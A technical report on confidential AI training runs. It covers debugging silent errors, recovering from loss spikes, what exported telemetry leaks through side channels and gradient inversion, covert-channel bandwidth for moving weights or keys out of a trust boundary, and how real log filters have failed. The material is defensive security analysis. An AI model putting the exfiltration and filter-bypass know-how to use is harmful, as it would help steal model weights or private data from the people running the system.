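OpenAI's account of training GPT-4.5 supports the objection. In a video about the run, its staff described a bug in torch.sum, PyTorch's summation function. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the bug caused silent errors that took extensive debugging to isolate. ZenML's *Training and deploying GPT-4.5* adds that it appeared rarely but consistently throughout the run, and that OpenAI was tracking many statistics besides the loss. Few engineers would think to write a check for addition. However, these summaries are second-hand, and they are better evidence that such bugs exist than that someone had to read tensors to find this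 one.

Other problems don't show up in the loss. Midway through training, the K2 Team's 3.7-billion-parameter model lost about 28 points on one benchmark and 15 on another without a loss spike, then recovered by the next test. A program inside the CVM could detect such drops by running the same benchmarks and exporting the scores.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much choosing the checks in advance weakens diagnosis. On 20 production bugs, they compared their full system, which fingerprints the input and output of nearly every operation in the model, with a version limited to 40 hand-picked points. The limited version pinpointed only two of the bugs. So the objection holds for hand-picked logs but is weaker against a system that fingerprints nearly every operation.

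OpGuard runs a suspect job and a reference job from the same checkpoint and finds the first operation where their fingerprints differ. ByteDance's engineers had spent five days on the embedding bug, and with OpGuard they needed about 15 minutes. A harder case took 14 days by hand and 30 minutes with the tool. A single flipped bit had sent a token to the wrong group of experts (the specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model), and the program failed about 30 operations later with a tensor-shape error. Engineers traced the path through the log and then stress-tested the operation. The usual debugging mode slows a job by 25% to 45%, while saving every tensor would make it about 3,000 times slower.

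People didn't have to read full tensors in these cases, but they did read operation names, tensor shapes, call stacks and source code, which reveal the model's design. In case (b) a researcher could read these inside the boundary. In case (c) the lab would have to reproduce the bug elsewhere or use an emergency procedure.

OpGuard would also need changes for a confidential run. Its short preparation phase uses the GPU's profiling interface, which CC mode appears to block, so a lab would probably run this phase on dummy weights first. The main phase orders events with the GPU's global timer, which still works under CC mode.

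The method needs a reference run that computes the same thing correctly, and sometimes there isn't one. It also depends on the fault reappearing. One silent error occurred on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the smaller job left out the faulty machine. A lab that moves a confidential job to a small test cluster for debugging could fail to reproduce a fault for the same reason.

### How far automatic recovery goes

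A lab can also avoid diagnosing many spikes by recovering from them automatically. AMD's *Fault tolerance and elastic training*, a guide for users of its GPUs, recommends leaving on the check for NaN in the loss and gradients. NVIDIA's software can also skip a step if the same GPU has produced an abnormal gradient at that step more than once. Ling's developers skip the update when the loss spikes and lower the learning rate if the spike persists. They credit this with steadier benchmark gains, but the evidence is their own comparison.

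**Clipping**, which scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, is less effective on its own. The K2 Team clipped gradients at a norm of 1.0 throughout, and its largest model still had hundreds of spikes. Clipping cannot repair a NaN, and because it limits the size of an update but not its direction, one huge corrupted value can still dominate the gradient.

**Rolling back** to an earlier checkpoint has the best evidence. The K2 Team's monitor checks the recent loss every 30 minutes. If the loss has stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once, the monitor restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. In the first phase of training the largest model, 69% of the spikes fell in stretches that the team later discarded, so they never affected the finished model. In the second phase, 35% did.

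The monitor needs only the loss, so it could run inside the CVM and report the chosen checkpoint to the infrastructure engineer. But its thresholds are fixed loss values, so someone has to reset them when the data or the model changes.

Automatic recovery can also get stuck restarting from the same checkpoint. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there or within a few steps. The spikes there stopped only after a rollback to step 196,000. Soon afterwards, the run resumed more than 40 times from step 200,500 and got past the problem only after a rollback to step 200,000.

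The K2 Team lets the monitor repeat itself because repeated failures at one step alert an engineer, who then decides how far to go back. That decision seems to need only the loss curve and the step numbers, so it is possible in case (b) and perhaps in case (c). A program could also try progressively older checkpoints automatically, but this would discard more work. If the replays used the same data each time, the batches alone did not cause the spike. Either an unstable model state or a corrupted weight in the later checkpoint would explain it, and a successful rollback doesn't show which.

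Recovery also depends on a visible symptom. If a fault in the queries or keys barely moves the loss, no monitor triggers a rollback, and the damage enters every later checkpoint. To catch these faults, a lab has to use redundant computation or fingerprints throughout the run.

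## How much can exported logs and metrics reveal?

The checks described so far can run inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM) and export only a GPU number, an error code or a one-word verdict. Engineers usually also want their dashboards to show the loss, the throughput and each GPU's temperature. In case (b), these signals go to infrastructure staff who aren't allowed to see plaintext. A thief who breaks into the monitoring system gets them too.

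Exported logs and metrics can leak secrets in two ways. A reader may be able to infer something secret from honest telemetry, which reports exactly what it should. Compromised code or an insider may also use a permitted output as a covert channel to carry other information. To assess the first risk, a lab has to consider what the numbers mean. The second depends only on how much data the lab exports, because any number can be made to stand for anything.

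### What honest telemetry gives away

Loss curves show how far a run has got, how well it is going and when the engineers rolled back. Competitors would like to know this, but the K2 Team and Marin publish their curves. Each point is an average over a batch, so it contains very little information about any one text. The loss on a single document is more sensitive because an unusually low value suggests that the model trained on that document, which matters if the data is medical or otherwise private.

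Gradients are dangerous because an attacker can often reconstruct the text that produced them. *MineGrad* (2026) tests this on LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The attack recovered 98% to 100% of the tokens from batches of eight sequences and 42% to 52% from batches of 64. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) reports a similar decline with larger batches on BERT, an older language model, but its attack still recovered substantial private data from batches of 64 to 128. The attack in *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) recovered meaningful text at a batch size of 128.

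The averaged gradient that an all-reduce produces in a frontier run covers many more sequences than any of these tests did. Before the all-reduce, however, each GPU holds a gradient for only its own share of the batch, which may be a few sequences, so a memory dump from one GPU could be easier to attack than the averaged gradient.

These attacks need the full gradient, with one number for each trained weight. A gradient norm is not enough, because countless different gradients have the same norm. But a statistic can reveal data if it is detailed enough. For example, only the embedding table rows for tokens in the batch receive a gradient, unless the model also uses the table for its output. Someone who could see the norm of every row could therefore list those tokens.

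Power and temperature readings can identify a model that the attacker has seen before. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) ran transformer models on an NVIDIA A40 data-centre GPU and recorded both readings seven times a second for two minutes, using a standard command that needs no special privileges. They trained a classifier on 100 recordings per model. Given four families of language models, it picked the right one 89% of the time on average. Within a family, it identified the number of attention heads or layers every time. Accuracy barely fell when other programs were running on the same GPU.

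This attack probably doesn't transfer to a frontier training run. The models had at most about 3 billion parameters and were running inference, not training. The classifier could only choose among models it had seen, which wouldn't include a lab's new design. A power trace from a training GPU would still show how long each step takes and roughly how much of that time goes to communication.

Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the leak to NVIDIA, which replied that telemetry should be off in more sensitive uses such as confidential computing. But Asad and Grunseid could still read power and utilisation with the protections on. A confidential GPU belongs entirely to one CVM, so other customers can't read its sensors through their own virtual machines, and the leak would come from the lab exporting the readings.

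Even coarse readings reveal what kind of work a GPU is doing. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) provides data for recognising 26 classes of neural network from readings such as utilisation and temperature. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine counters, read once a second, to separate training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Their tests included models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

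Timings reveal more when combined with facts that the cloud host already knows. Training on one token takes about six arithmetic operations per weight. Suppose the host knows that a job uses 10,000 GPUs, guesses that each does 400 trillion useful operations a second, and sees a throughput of 1.7 million tokens a second. The size of the model is then about

(10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ÷ (6 × 1.7 × 10⁶) ≈ 390 billion weights.

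The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and for a mixture-of-experts model it covers only the weights used for each token. Still, a lab that wants to hide its model's size shouldn't share throughput figures with the host.

Finer timings can reveal a model's individual layers. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack called Leaky DNN, in which the attacker infers the types and order of layers from the delays when a GPU switches between two users' programs. It worked on models during training, but the attacker had to share the GPU. That rules it out for a confidential run on current NVIDIA hardware, where virtual machines don't share GPUs.

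Kernel names reveal even more, because each type and size of layer tends to call a particular GPU function. In *InferNet*, Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues (2023) collected the names with summary figures such as execution times and memory use, but not the order in which the kernels ran. From this data they identified all 90 architectures in their test set, and using only the three most informative kernel features was almost as accurate. Accuracy fell to 75% when they moved to a different GPU model. Like the power attack, this one matches a model against known candidates, but the names would still suggest which kinds of layer an unfamiliar architecture uses. CC mode appears to block the interface that collects kernel names, so the risk arises mainly when a lab exports traces from its own instrumentation or from a run in DevTools mode.

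An observer can learn a model's design from its tensor shapes without an attack. A table of 128,000 by 4,096 numbers suggests a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers. Adding up the sizes of all the weight tensors gives the number of weights. Unedited Flight Recorder entries would reveal much of this information.

Text logs are the hardest to judge because nobody knows in advance what they will contain. In *Logging, debugging and error management in Confidential Computing*, Bursell warned that any message the host can read may leak vital information about the workload. Bursell considered it unrealistic to limit all messages to what suits a finished deployment, and recommended separate logging profiles for different stages.

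The table ranks these exports from most to least revealing for a lab training a new model. Full crash dumps and gradients would reveal more than any of them.

| Export | What an honest export reveals | Evidence for large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Text logs | Anything, including code, settings and data | No studies needed: the contents are readable |
| Tensor shapes | Most of the architecture and the number of weights | Direct, whatever the size of the run |
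| Kernel names | Types of layer, or the exact model if it is already known | Tested on 90 existing models, not on a large run |
| Timings and throughput | Approximate size of the model and how the lab splits it | Simple arithmetic, with a large margin of error |
| Power, temperature and utilisation | That the job is training, and its rhythm | Good for recognising training, weak for architecture |
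| Loss curve | Progress and rollbacks | Labs have published theirs |
| Overall gradient norm | Stability of the run | The attacks above need the full gradient |
| Error codes and GPU numbers | Reliability of the hardware | Almost nothing about the model |

Tensor shapes rank high because the architecture is secret in this example. Showing the shapes to the lab's infrastructure engineers reveals nothing new if they already know the architecture, but sending the same data to the cloud host might reveal it.

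### What the host sees without any exports

A lab that exported nothing would still reveal information about its training run to the data center operator through its power use. *EasyRider* (2026) explains that the GPUs in a synchronous run raise and lower their power use together. In large clusters, power use may drop by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second. These drops happen every few seconds at the end of a step, and every few minutes during a checkpoint, a restart, a fault or a stalled collective. With a power meter, the operator could count the steps and might notice a hang before PyTorch's ten-minute watchdog times out.

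Grid monitoring data can also reveal training activity. According to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), sites that share one training job show the same rhythm in their power use, even if they connect to different substations. An outsider with this data could therefore work out that several data centres are training one model together.

Operators can hide the pulses that training creates in power use, although their aim is to smooth out power swings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a small program that does this by drawing up to 800 watts. On a region-scale cluster, it removed the training pulses completely. The program uses extra electricity, and total power use still shows that the cluster is busy.

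The host's switches also carry the traffic between servers. Encryption hides the contents, but the host can see which machines exchange data, when, and how much. Splitting a model across many servers produces a different traffic pattern from giving each server a complete copy, so the host can probably tell which the lab is doing. Similarly, Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that encrypting memory hides its contents but leaves the access patterns visible.

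Gu and colleagues looked for leaks between the CVM and an H100. The CVM's driver sends commands to a management processor on the GPU through memory that the host can read. They found that the commands are encrypted but their headers are not, and that the length field in a header is often enough to identify the type of command. They also timed 4,394 small transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. To close these leaks, they suggested encrypting the headers and either making every call take the same time or adding random delays, but they did not measure how much this would slow the GPU.

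These commands manage the GPU and do not launch the model's calculations, so the leak is probably minor. NVIDIA's software for launching kernels is closed-source, and Gu and colleagues could only speculate about how it works under confidential computing. They also read about 4 million addresses and found 1,042 control registers that still returned values to the host. NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers mean.

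Someone who can put an antenna near the chip may learn much more. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted a model's parameters from electromagnetic measurements close to a GPU's Tensor Cores, the units that do most of the matrix arithmetic. In a more exploratory test, they detected leakage from 100 centimetres away through glass. Such attacks usually combine many measurements of the same weights, so they should be harder during training, when the weights change at every step. However, hyperparameters such as the number of layers stay the same throughout.

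Researchers have published few attacks on transformers inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), but this is weak evidence of safety. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) reports that nobody has systematically studied transformer-specific side channels in TEEs.

### How much a covert channel could carry

Now suppose that an attacker controls the training program and can choose every number it exports. If the lab allows 1,000 metrics of 32 bits every ten seconds, the channel can carry

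1,000 × 32 bits ÷ 10 s = 3,200 bits/s = 400 bytes/s.

That is about 35 MB a day, or 3.1 GB over a 90-day run. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1 TB, so the attacker would get 0.3% of it. The total is far below the 50 GB a month that RAND allowed at its fifth security level.

Most dashboards show separate readings for each GPU, so the amount of exported data grows with the number of GPUs. One 32-bit metric from each of 100,000 GPUs every ten seconds comes to 311 GB in 90 days, nearly a third of the model's size. The nine counters in Rahman and Tajdari's study, read once a second on every GPU, would produce 1 TB in just over three days.

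| Export | Maximum rate | Time to carry 1 TB | Time to carry a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five verdicts, once an hour | 2.3 bits an hour | About 390 million years | Under five days |
| 1,000 metrics every 10 seconds | 400 bytes/s | 79 years | One report |
| One metric per GPU every 10 seconds | 40 KB/s | 289 days | One report |
| Nine metrics per GPU every second | 3.6 MB/s | 3.2 days | One report |
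| Free text, 1 KB/s per GPU | 100 MB/s | Under three hours | Immediate |

The last three rows assume 100,000 GPUs. All the figures are upper limits, because an attacker who wanted to avoid notice would have to keep the dashboards looking normal and could send out less data. A lab should still plan for the maximum, since it can't know how skilled the attacker is.

A limit on volume therefore protects the weights of a large model but not small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key fits in eight metrics. At 400 bytes a second, a 10 KB description of a new training method would take 25 seconds to export, and 10 MB of source code would take about seven hours.

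Leaking the key to a model's encrypted checkpoints may be as damaging as leaking the model. Training programs write their checkpoints to storage that often belongs to the cloud host, so a host that learns the key can decrypt them even if the volume of exported logs and metrics is limited. The lab can prevent this by keeping the key in a separate program that encrypts the checkpoints without giving the training code access to the key. A thief would then have to move the weights themselves out through the logs and metrics.

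Other defences restrict the outputs in advance. Google's Encrypted Zone, a system for running untrusted code inside a TEE, drops any metric whose name is not on a declared list and allows only a small set of values for each label. A fixed reporting schedule also helps, because a program that controls when it reports can convey information through the timing. Gloria Z suggests using the bandwidth of the network cable as a physical limit, which holds even if the software fails. The cable would have to be very slow, since a link of one megabit per second could carry 0.97 TB in 90 days.

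### What rounding, aggregation and noise would cost

Rounding reduces how much information each metric can carry. A metric rounded to 1,000 possible values carries about 10 bits instead of 32, which would cut the 3.1 GB to about 1 GB. Engineers would lose little in most cases. The K2 Team's one-step spike from 0.89 to 1.07 would be just as visible with two decimal places, and Aegis would still detect a GPU that spends 20% less time than average in a collective.

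Some faults, such as ByteDance's embedding bug, have effects smaller than the rounding, so a program inside the CVM would have to check for them at full precision and export the result.

Reporting less often has a similar effect. Chaudhuri and colleagues collected about 840 power readings in each two-minute recording. At one reading a minute they would have had two, which would hide most of the pattern but still show the average power. However, a brief stall could fall between two reports. Minder, ByteDance's fault detector, samples every second, so it would have to run inside the CVM.

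Aggregation combines readings from many GPUs into one. Exporting only the average across 100,000 GPUs divides the channel's capacity by 100,000, but it also hides a faulty machine, as in the earlier example of one GPU with ten times the normal loss. A better export would include the average and the ID of the most unusual GPU, which adds only 17 bits for a cluster of that size. A compromised program could still export a false average or the wrong ID, so aggregation limits only how much the program can send.

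Even a strict combination of these measures could still let a key leak. Ten 10-bit metrics reported every ten minutes would carry only 162 KB in 90 days, but the key would fit in three reports, which take half an hour to send.

Differential privacy adds random noise so that an output depends very little on any single training example. Formally, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible outputs,

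Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.1, changing one example raises the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%.

Suppose a batch has 4,000 sequences and the program caps each sequence's loss at 10. Changing one sequence can then move the average by at most 10 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0025. A standard method adds Laplace noise with a scale of 0.0025 ÷ ε. For ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.035, and the spike from 0.89 to 1.07 remains visible. For ε = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.35 and the noise hides the spike, though the K2 Team's larger spike, from 0.9 to 5.4, would still be visible.

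This calculation covers a single report, but each example also affects the weights, and through them every later loss value. Over 450,000 steps at ε = 0.1 each, the total ε could reach 45,000. Tighter accounting methods still leave it in the thousands, which is too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee. To get a meaningful guarantee for a whole loss curve, the lab would have to add much more noise, publish far fewer points or make the training itself differentially private.

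Differential privacy also protects only individual examples, not the architecture, hyperparameters or weights, which are what most labs worry about. It is most useful for a lab that trains on personal records and wants to report metrics such as the loss on each hospital's data.

Noise also reduces the capacity of a covert channel, provided that the attacker does not control the program that adds it. If the noise has a standard deviation one hundredth as large as the signal's, Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives a limit of

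½ · log₂(1 + 100²) ≈ 6.6 bits per value.

At that rate, a 256-bit key needs at least 39 values instead of eight. The engineers would see slightly less precise curves, and the attacker would still need only one report of 1,000 metrics to export the key.

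## How are logs and metrics filtered before they leave?

A lab can limit these leaks with an export policy, a fixed set of rules for which telemetry may leave the trust boundary and in what form. The published examples come mainly from services that answer users' questions with a finished model. Nearly all use an allowlist, which blocks anything not approved in advance.

### Metrics

In Google's Encrypted Zone, the untrusted program runs in a sandbox, and a separate program called the enforcer controls what comes out. Google describes four steps:

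1. While it handles requests, the sandboxed program produces metrics in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry.
2. The enforcer intercepts them before they leave the TEE.
3. It compares them with a declared policy and removes any metric or label that doesn't match. The program cannot invent new metrics while it runs.
4. It passes what remains to the host's logging system.

A label is a tag attached to a metric, such as "phase = backward". The policy has to restrict labels as well as names, because a program could otherwise attach a sentence of training text to a metric with an approved name. If the policy allows only four values for a label, each use of the label carries at most two bits. The program still sets the metric's numeric value, which could also encode training text, and Google describes limits only on names and labels. A lab that distrusts its training code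 would have to round the values and report them on a fixed schedule.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how engineers monitor a system that summarises WhatsApp messages inside a TEE. Each service keeps counters, which hold only numbers. Meta considers them safe to export without a filter inside the TEE, although the engineers who own each service review them. A program outside the CVM collects the counters at regular intervals, and a configuration file determines which of them reach Meta's monitoring system.

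This is reasonable if the code can be trusted, since a count of requests contains no messages. It would be a poor model for case (c), where researchers write the training code and could store a model weight in a counter, as in RAND's example of the fake loss.

Meta is stricter about readings from the operating system. It exports total CPU and memory use, disk use, and a few GPU readings (utilisation, memory, temperature and power), but never per-process CPU or memory figures. It also limits the time resolution of these readings.

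### Free text

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The servers avoid the problem of text logs by having no general-purpose logging mechanism, and only pre-specified, structured and audited logs and metrics can leave them. A structured log has fixed fields, such as an error class and a time, instead of the sentences in an ordinary log.

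Apple filters logs and metrics because ordinary services can leak user data by accident. A new version of an AI service might start logging user data without any outsider noticing, and a load balancer might record thousands of requests while engineers troubleshoot it. Apple also left out remote shells and debugging tools, so its staff see only a small, fixed set of operational metrics.

In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a background program called splunkloggingd filters the logs that leave each server. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company has published the program's source code and pays up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a deployment or configuration mistake that discloses data.

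Meta keeps text logs and filters them line by line:

1. Each service in the CVM sends its log lines to rsyslog, a standard Linux logging program, under its own identifier.
2. rsyslog writes every line to a file that stays inside the TEE.
3. It also hands each line to a small export program, which applies two sets of rules. Meta manages the rules for shared infrastructure centrally. For the rest, the engineers who own an application go through its logs and list message patterns that help with troubleshooting and contain no user data.
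4. The export program drops every line that matches no rule and sends the others to a gateway outside the CVM.

The filtering rules are part of the CVM image, so changing them requires a code change, a review and a new measurement. Operating system logs never leave.

Meta's applications also produce structured error logs with fields such as the operation, the error class and a stack trace. The application itself removes sensitive material from the trace before sending it.

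When these logs are not enough, operators can query a diagnostic service inside the CVM. It offers a fixed set of operations and rate-limits some of them. Its crash reports omit any stack frame that the service cannot match to a known function, because memory corruption may have written user data to the stack. A training team could use the same rule, since a corrupted stack may also contain tokens or weights.

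Meta makes one exception to its filtering. Logs can leave without restriction from when the CVM starts until it has created the key that identifies it to users and tied that key to its attestation report. No user data has arrived by then, and the CVM cannot return to this phase later.

In a training run, the phase could last until the key server releases the keys. Most of Alibaba's failed jobs did so within minutes of starting, and engineers would be able to read complete logs for any of these failures that occurred before the keys arrived. If the training code is secret, the lab would have to deliver it encrypted and decrypt it at the end of the phase.

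### How filters fail

Meta hired the security company NCC Group to review its system, and the review took 115 person-days in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses in the log filter, both of which Meta has fixed.

Meta had meant to block every line containing characters outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Such characters suggest that a line may include data no programmer wrote. But the filter's code never checked for them.

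Developers could also mark a log message as safe by including an approved tag. Meta preferred tags to full patterns because tags keep working when someone rewords a message. But the filter accepted a tag anywhere in the line, even inside another word. If the approved tag were "SAFE", a line that began "UNSAFE: batch contents" would have passed. A pattern that has to match the whole line avoids this, but it breaks more often. Even a strict pattern such as "GPU [number] timed out" lets a program choose the number, which could encode private data.

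A filter also can't protect data that leaves by another route. In the developer preview of Encrypted Zone, programs can write to standard output and standard error, the two streams where most software prints its messages. The sandboxed program inherits these streams from the container around it, so the text never reaches the enforcer. Google calls this a temporary security gap. In the production version, it plans either to disable the streams or to require a recorded emergency event before anyone reads them. It suggests that developers report errors as structured metrics instead.

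Bakos Lang and colleagues found a similar gap at Meta. The CVM started any network interface that the host's hypervisor presented to it, so private data could have left through one. Meta fixed this too. A training CVM needs network interfaces to exchange gradients with other servers, so the lab would have to allow only encrypted connections to machines that have passed attestation.

NCC also found that the WhatsApp app checked that it was talking to an approved TEE, but not which approved service was running there. An attacker who controlled the network could have sent a user's messages to a different approved service, and if that service legitimately logged its requests, the messages would have ended up in its logs. Meta's clients now check which service they have reached.

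A training team could make the same mistake with debug images. Google Cloud's *Monitor and debug workloads* describes two images for Confidential Space, a service that runs a program in a CVM on data from several parties. The debug image has an SSH server for remote logins and keeps the machine running after the job ends. Google recommends the debug image until the code works and the production image once the data is sensitive. A lab with a similar pair would approve the debug image for dummy data and the production image for the real run. Its key server must release the real keys only to the production image.

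*Observability vs. Confidentiality*, an unsigned guide for practitioners, explains that a key server can easily reject debug builds by requiring an exact measurement, because a debug build has a different one. The CPU's debug setting is harder to catch because the measurement does not include it.

Bursell recommended a separate logging profile for each stage of deployment, and also wanted organisations to monitor and log the use of each profile. Without such a record, a lab might not notice that someone had left a permissive profile on.

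### Who decides what leaves

Apple and Meta each write and run their own service and decide what it logs. Training in someone else's data centre involves at least two parties, so they have to split that decision.

Confidential Space divides control over logs and metrics between the author of the program and the operator who runs it. By default, standard output and standard error appear on the machine's console, and the operator can send them to Google Cloud's logging service. The author can forbid this with a setting called a launch policy. The operator can turn on memory-use tracking only if the author allows it.

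When a program fails, the operator sees only the message "workload finished with a non-zero return code". That is enough to restart the job, which the operator can configure the production image to do automatically, but not to tell a defective GPU from a bug. In case (b), an infrastructure engineer with only this message would have to wake a researcher after almost every failure that a restart didn't fix.

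NVIDIA divides the decision in a similar way in its reference design for serving confidential models. According to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the company that owns the model controls which events the software emits, and the platform operator controls whether to collect them. Logging of prompts and responses should be off by default. The design sorts telemetry by where it comes from:

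- Host metrics cover the CPU, memory, disks, network cards, GPU health, GPU mode and firmware, and whether the CVM has launched properly.
- Guest metrics come from inside the CVM and cover readiness, throughput, latency, GPU utilisation and application errors.
- Attestation records go to the security team's monitoring system. Each one identifies the machine, the image version, the measurement, the policy version and the verifier, and gives the decision and the reason for any failure. They leave out customer data, keys and even the names of confidential models.

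Most of this would suit training, but the guest metrics would need changes because throughput can reveal a model's size. NVIDIA also makes the model's owner responsible for keeping secrets out of debug traces, and the design has no separate program to check the traces.

| System | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | Does attestation cover them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted Zone (Google) | Whoever writes the declared policy | Not specified | Not specified |
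| Private Cloud Compute (Apple) | Apple | Several independent layers of review | Yes, for the filtering code |
| Private Processing, text logs (Meta) | Application owners, and Meta centrally for shared services | Code reviewers | Yes |
| Private Processing, counters (Meta) | Application owners | The service's owners, in a review | Only the code that produces the counters, not the choice of which to collect |
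| Confidential Space (Google Cloud) | The program's author sets limits and the operator chooses within them | Either party can block the export | Not specified |
| Reference design (NVIDIA) | The model's owner | The operator decides what to collect | Not specified for telemetry |

If a system's documentation is unclear about whether attestation covers the export rules, a lab can test this by building two images that differ only in those rules and comparing their attestation reports. If the reports do not differ, a host or an insider could loosen the rules without the key server detecting the change.

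Attestation prevents unannounced changes to the filtering rules but does not ensure that the rules are good. Both flaws in Meta's log filter were in code that was part of the attested image. Apple and Meta partly make up for this by letting outsiders inspect their software. Apple publishes every production image, and its customers' devices will not send data to a server whose software is not in the public log.

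A lab would not publish its training code, but it could put the export program in a separate component that contains no secrets and let outside reviewers read that component. The program would need to be the only way for telemetry to leave, and someone other than the researchers would need to approve changes to it.

### Full logs, encrypted for an auditor

Meta's unfiltered logs stay inside the CVM and would normally disappear with it. In a training run, this would destroy the most useful evidence about a crash. One solution is to export the full logs in encrypted form. *Observability vs. Confidentiality* suggests encrypting them to a key that only authorised auditors can use, and only after attestation checks. It cites no deployment, but the method needs only standard cryptography and could work as follows:

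1. The lab puts the auditor's public key in the CVM image. Anyone who swapped the key would change the measurement.
2. The CVM divides its logs into blocks. It encrypts each block with a new random key and encrypts that key with the auditor's public key.
3. It pads the blocks to a fixed size and sends them to ordinary storage on a fixed schedule. The host can store and delete them but can't read them, and it learns nothing from their size or timing.
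4. After a crash, the auditor requests access. The lab's key server releases the private key only to a protected machine that runs approved analysis software.
5. The auditor reads the logs there, and only a conclusion leaves.

The guide sorts log lines into three classes. Public lines, such as error rates, go to normal monitoring. Internal lines, such as request numbers, leave encrypted, with restricted access. Confidential lines, such as keys and plaintext data, never leave. In a training run, stack traces, file names and records of collective operations would count as internal, while batch text and tensor values would be confidential.

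It recommends that the application classify its own log lines, because a monitoring system would receive them too late to redact them. Google instead leaves the decision to the enforcer. The application's developers know best what a line contains, but the lab cannot rely on them if they are the people it wants to keep out. A lab could use both, with the application labelling each line and a separate program blocking anything outside the rules for its class.

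Encrypted logs bypass the limits on export volume, and logs from thousands of GPUs could carry out a whole model within days. They are unreadable without the private key, but a thief who obtained that key and had also compromised the training program could recover the entire model from log storage. Using a separate key for each day and automatically deleting logs after a week or two would limit the loss, as would requiring two people to approve each use of a key.

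### An export policy for a training run

The services above hide users' messages from engineers who are allowed to see the code. A redacted stack trace is safe at Meta because Meta's staff are allowed to know the functions in it. In case (b), the same trace could show infrastructure engineers how the lab builds its models, so a filtering policy for training has to hide more. It also has to give engineers more help with debugging, because one broken machine can stop an entire training run, whereas a chat service's other servers keep running when one fails.

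The policy below is an example for case (b). It assumes 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers that belong to a cloud company. A separate export program inside the trust boundary collects the data. It reads error codes and temperatures directly from the GPU driver, so the training code can't simply falsify them. It sends a fixed-size report every minute, whether or not anything has happened.

| Signal | Precision | Interval | Allowed labels | Who may read it |
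|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and highest loss | Two decimal places | 1 minute | None | Infrastructure engineers |
| Highest gradient norm | Two significant figures | 1 minute | None | Infrastructure engineers |
| Training speed and slowest step | Nearest 1% of a reference speed | 1 minute | None | Infrastructure engineers |
| Last complete checkpoint | Step number | 10 minutes | None | Infrastructure engineers |
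| Suspect GPU after a hang or slowdown | GPU number | 1 minute | Missing, mismatched, slow or network fault | Infrastructure engineers; the host learns which server |
| Result of a replay after a loss spike | One of five verdicts | 1 minute | GPU number | Infrastructure engineers |
| GPU error codes | XID number, 20 codes at most | 1 minute | GPU number | Infrastructure engineers, host, GPU vendor |
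| GPU memory errors | None, 1–10, 11–100 or more | 1 hour | GPU number | Infrastructure engineers, host, GPU vendor |
| Temperature, power and utilisation | 16 levels each | 1 minute | Server number | Infrastructure engineers |
| First process to crash | Exit code | 1 minute | GPU number and a random code for the place in the program | Infrastructure engineers; only researchers can decode the place |
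| Dropped log lines | Count, to the nearest power of ten | 1 minute | Name of the service | Infrastructure engineers |
| Key requests | Decision and reason | Each request | Machine, image version, measurement | Security team |
| Full logs, call stacks and collective records | Complete, encrypted | Continuous | None | Named auditors |

The key server produces the record of key requests itself, so that row does not depend on the export program.

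The loss needs two figures because an average hides short spikes. If a step takes five seconds, a report covers 12 steps. The K2 Team's one-step jump from 0.89 to 1.07 would move the average to

(11 × 0.89 + 1.07) ÷ 12 = 0.905

which looks like ordinary variation. The highest loss, 1.07, would be easy to see.

The policy expresses speed as a percentage of a reference that the researchers set inside the boundary. A drop to 85% alerts an engineer as well as a drop in tokens per second would, but a thief who reads the dashboard can't use the percentage to estimate the model's size.

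Power readings rounded to sixteen levels would still show a real slowdown. If the levels covered 0 to 1,000 watts, each would span 62.5 watts, and the drop from 687 to 543 watts that Asad and Grunseid measured would move a GPU down two levels.

When a library update rewords a message, an allowlist filter silently discards it. Engineers would see from a sudden rise in the count of dropped lines that something new is happening, even though they couldn't read the lines themselves.

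Temperature, power and utilisation readings make up most of the unencrypted volume. They use 12 bits per server per minute, or about 240 MB in total over 90 days, which is far less than the size of a large model's weights. An encryption key would still fit in one report, so the program that exports metrics should not have access to any keys.

The stalled run in the opening example would be quick to resolve under this policy. Within a minute or two, the engineer would see that one numbered GPU was missing from a collective, instead of seeing a loss curve that had stopped ten minutes ago. The engineer would remove that GPU's server, restart the run from the last complete checkpoint and investigate the cause later.

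### Faults the policy would leave undiagnosed

Faults that earlier runs actually met show where the policy falls short.

| Fault | What infrastructure engineers would see | What they could not find out |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3's data loader built an index that grew with the length of the run | Speed falling on the whole cluster, with normal temperatures | That the loader was responsible |
| Both halves of each SmolLM3 layer started from the same random numbers | Nothing unusual | That there was a fault at all |
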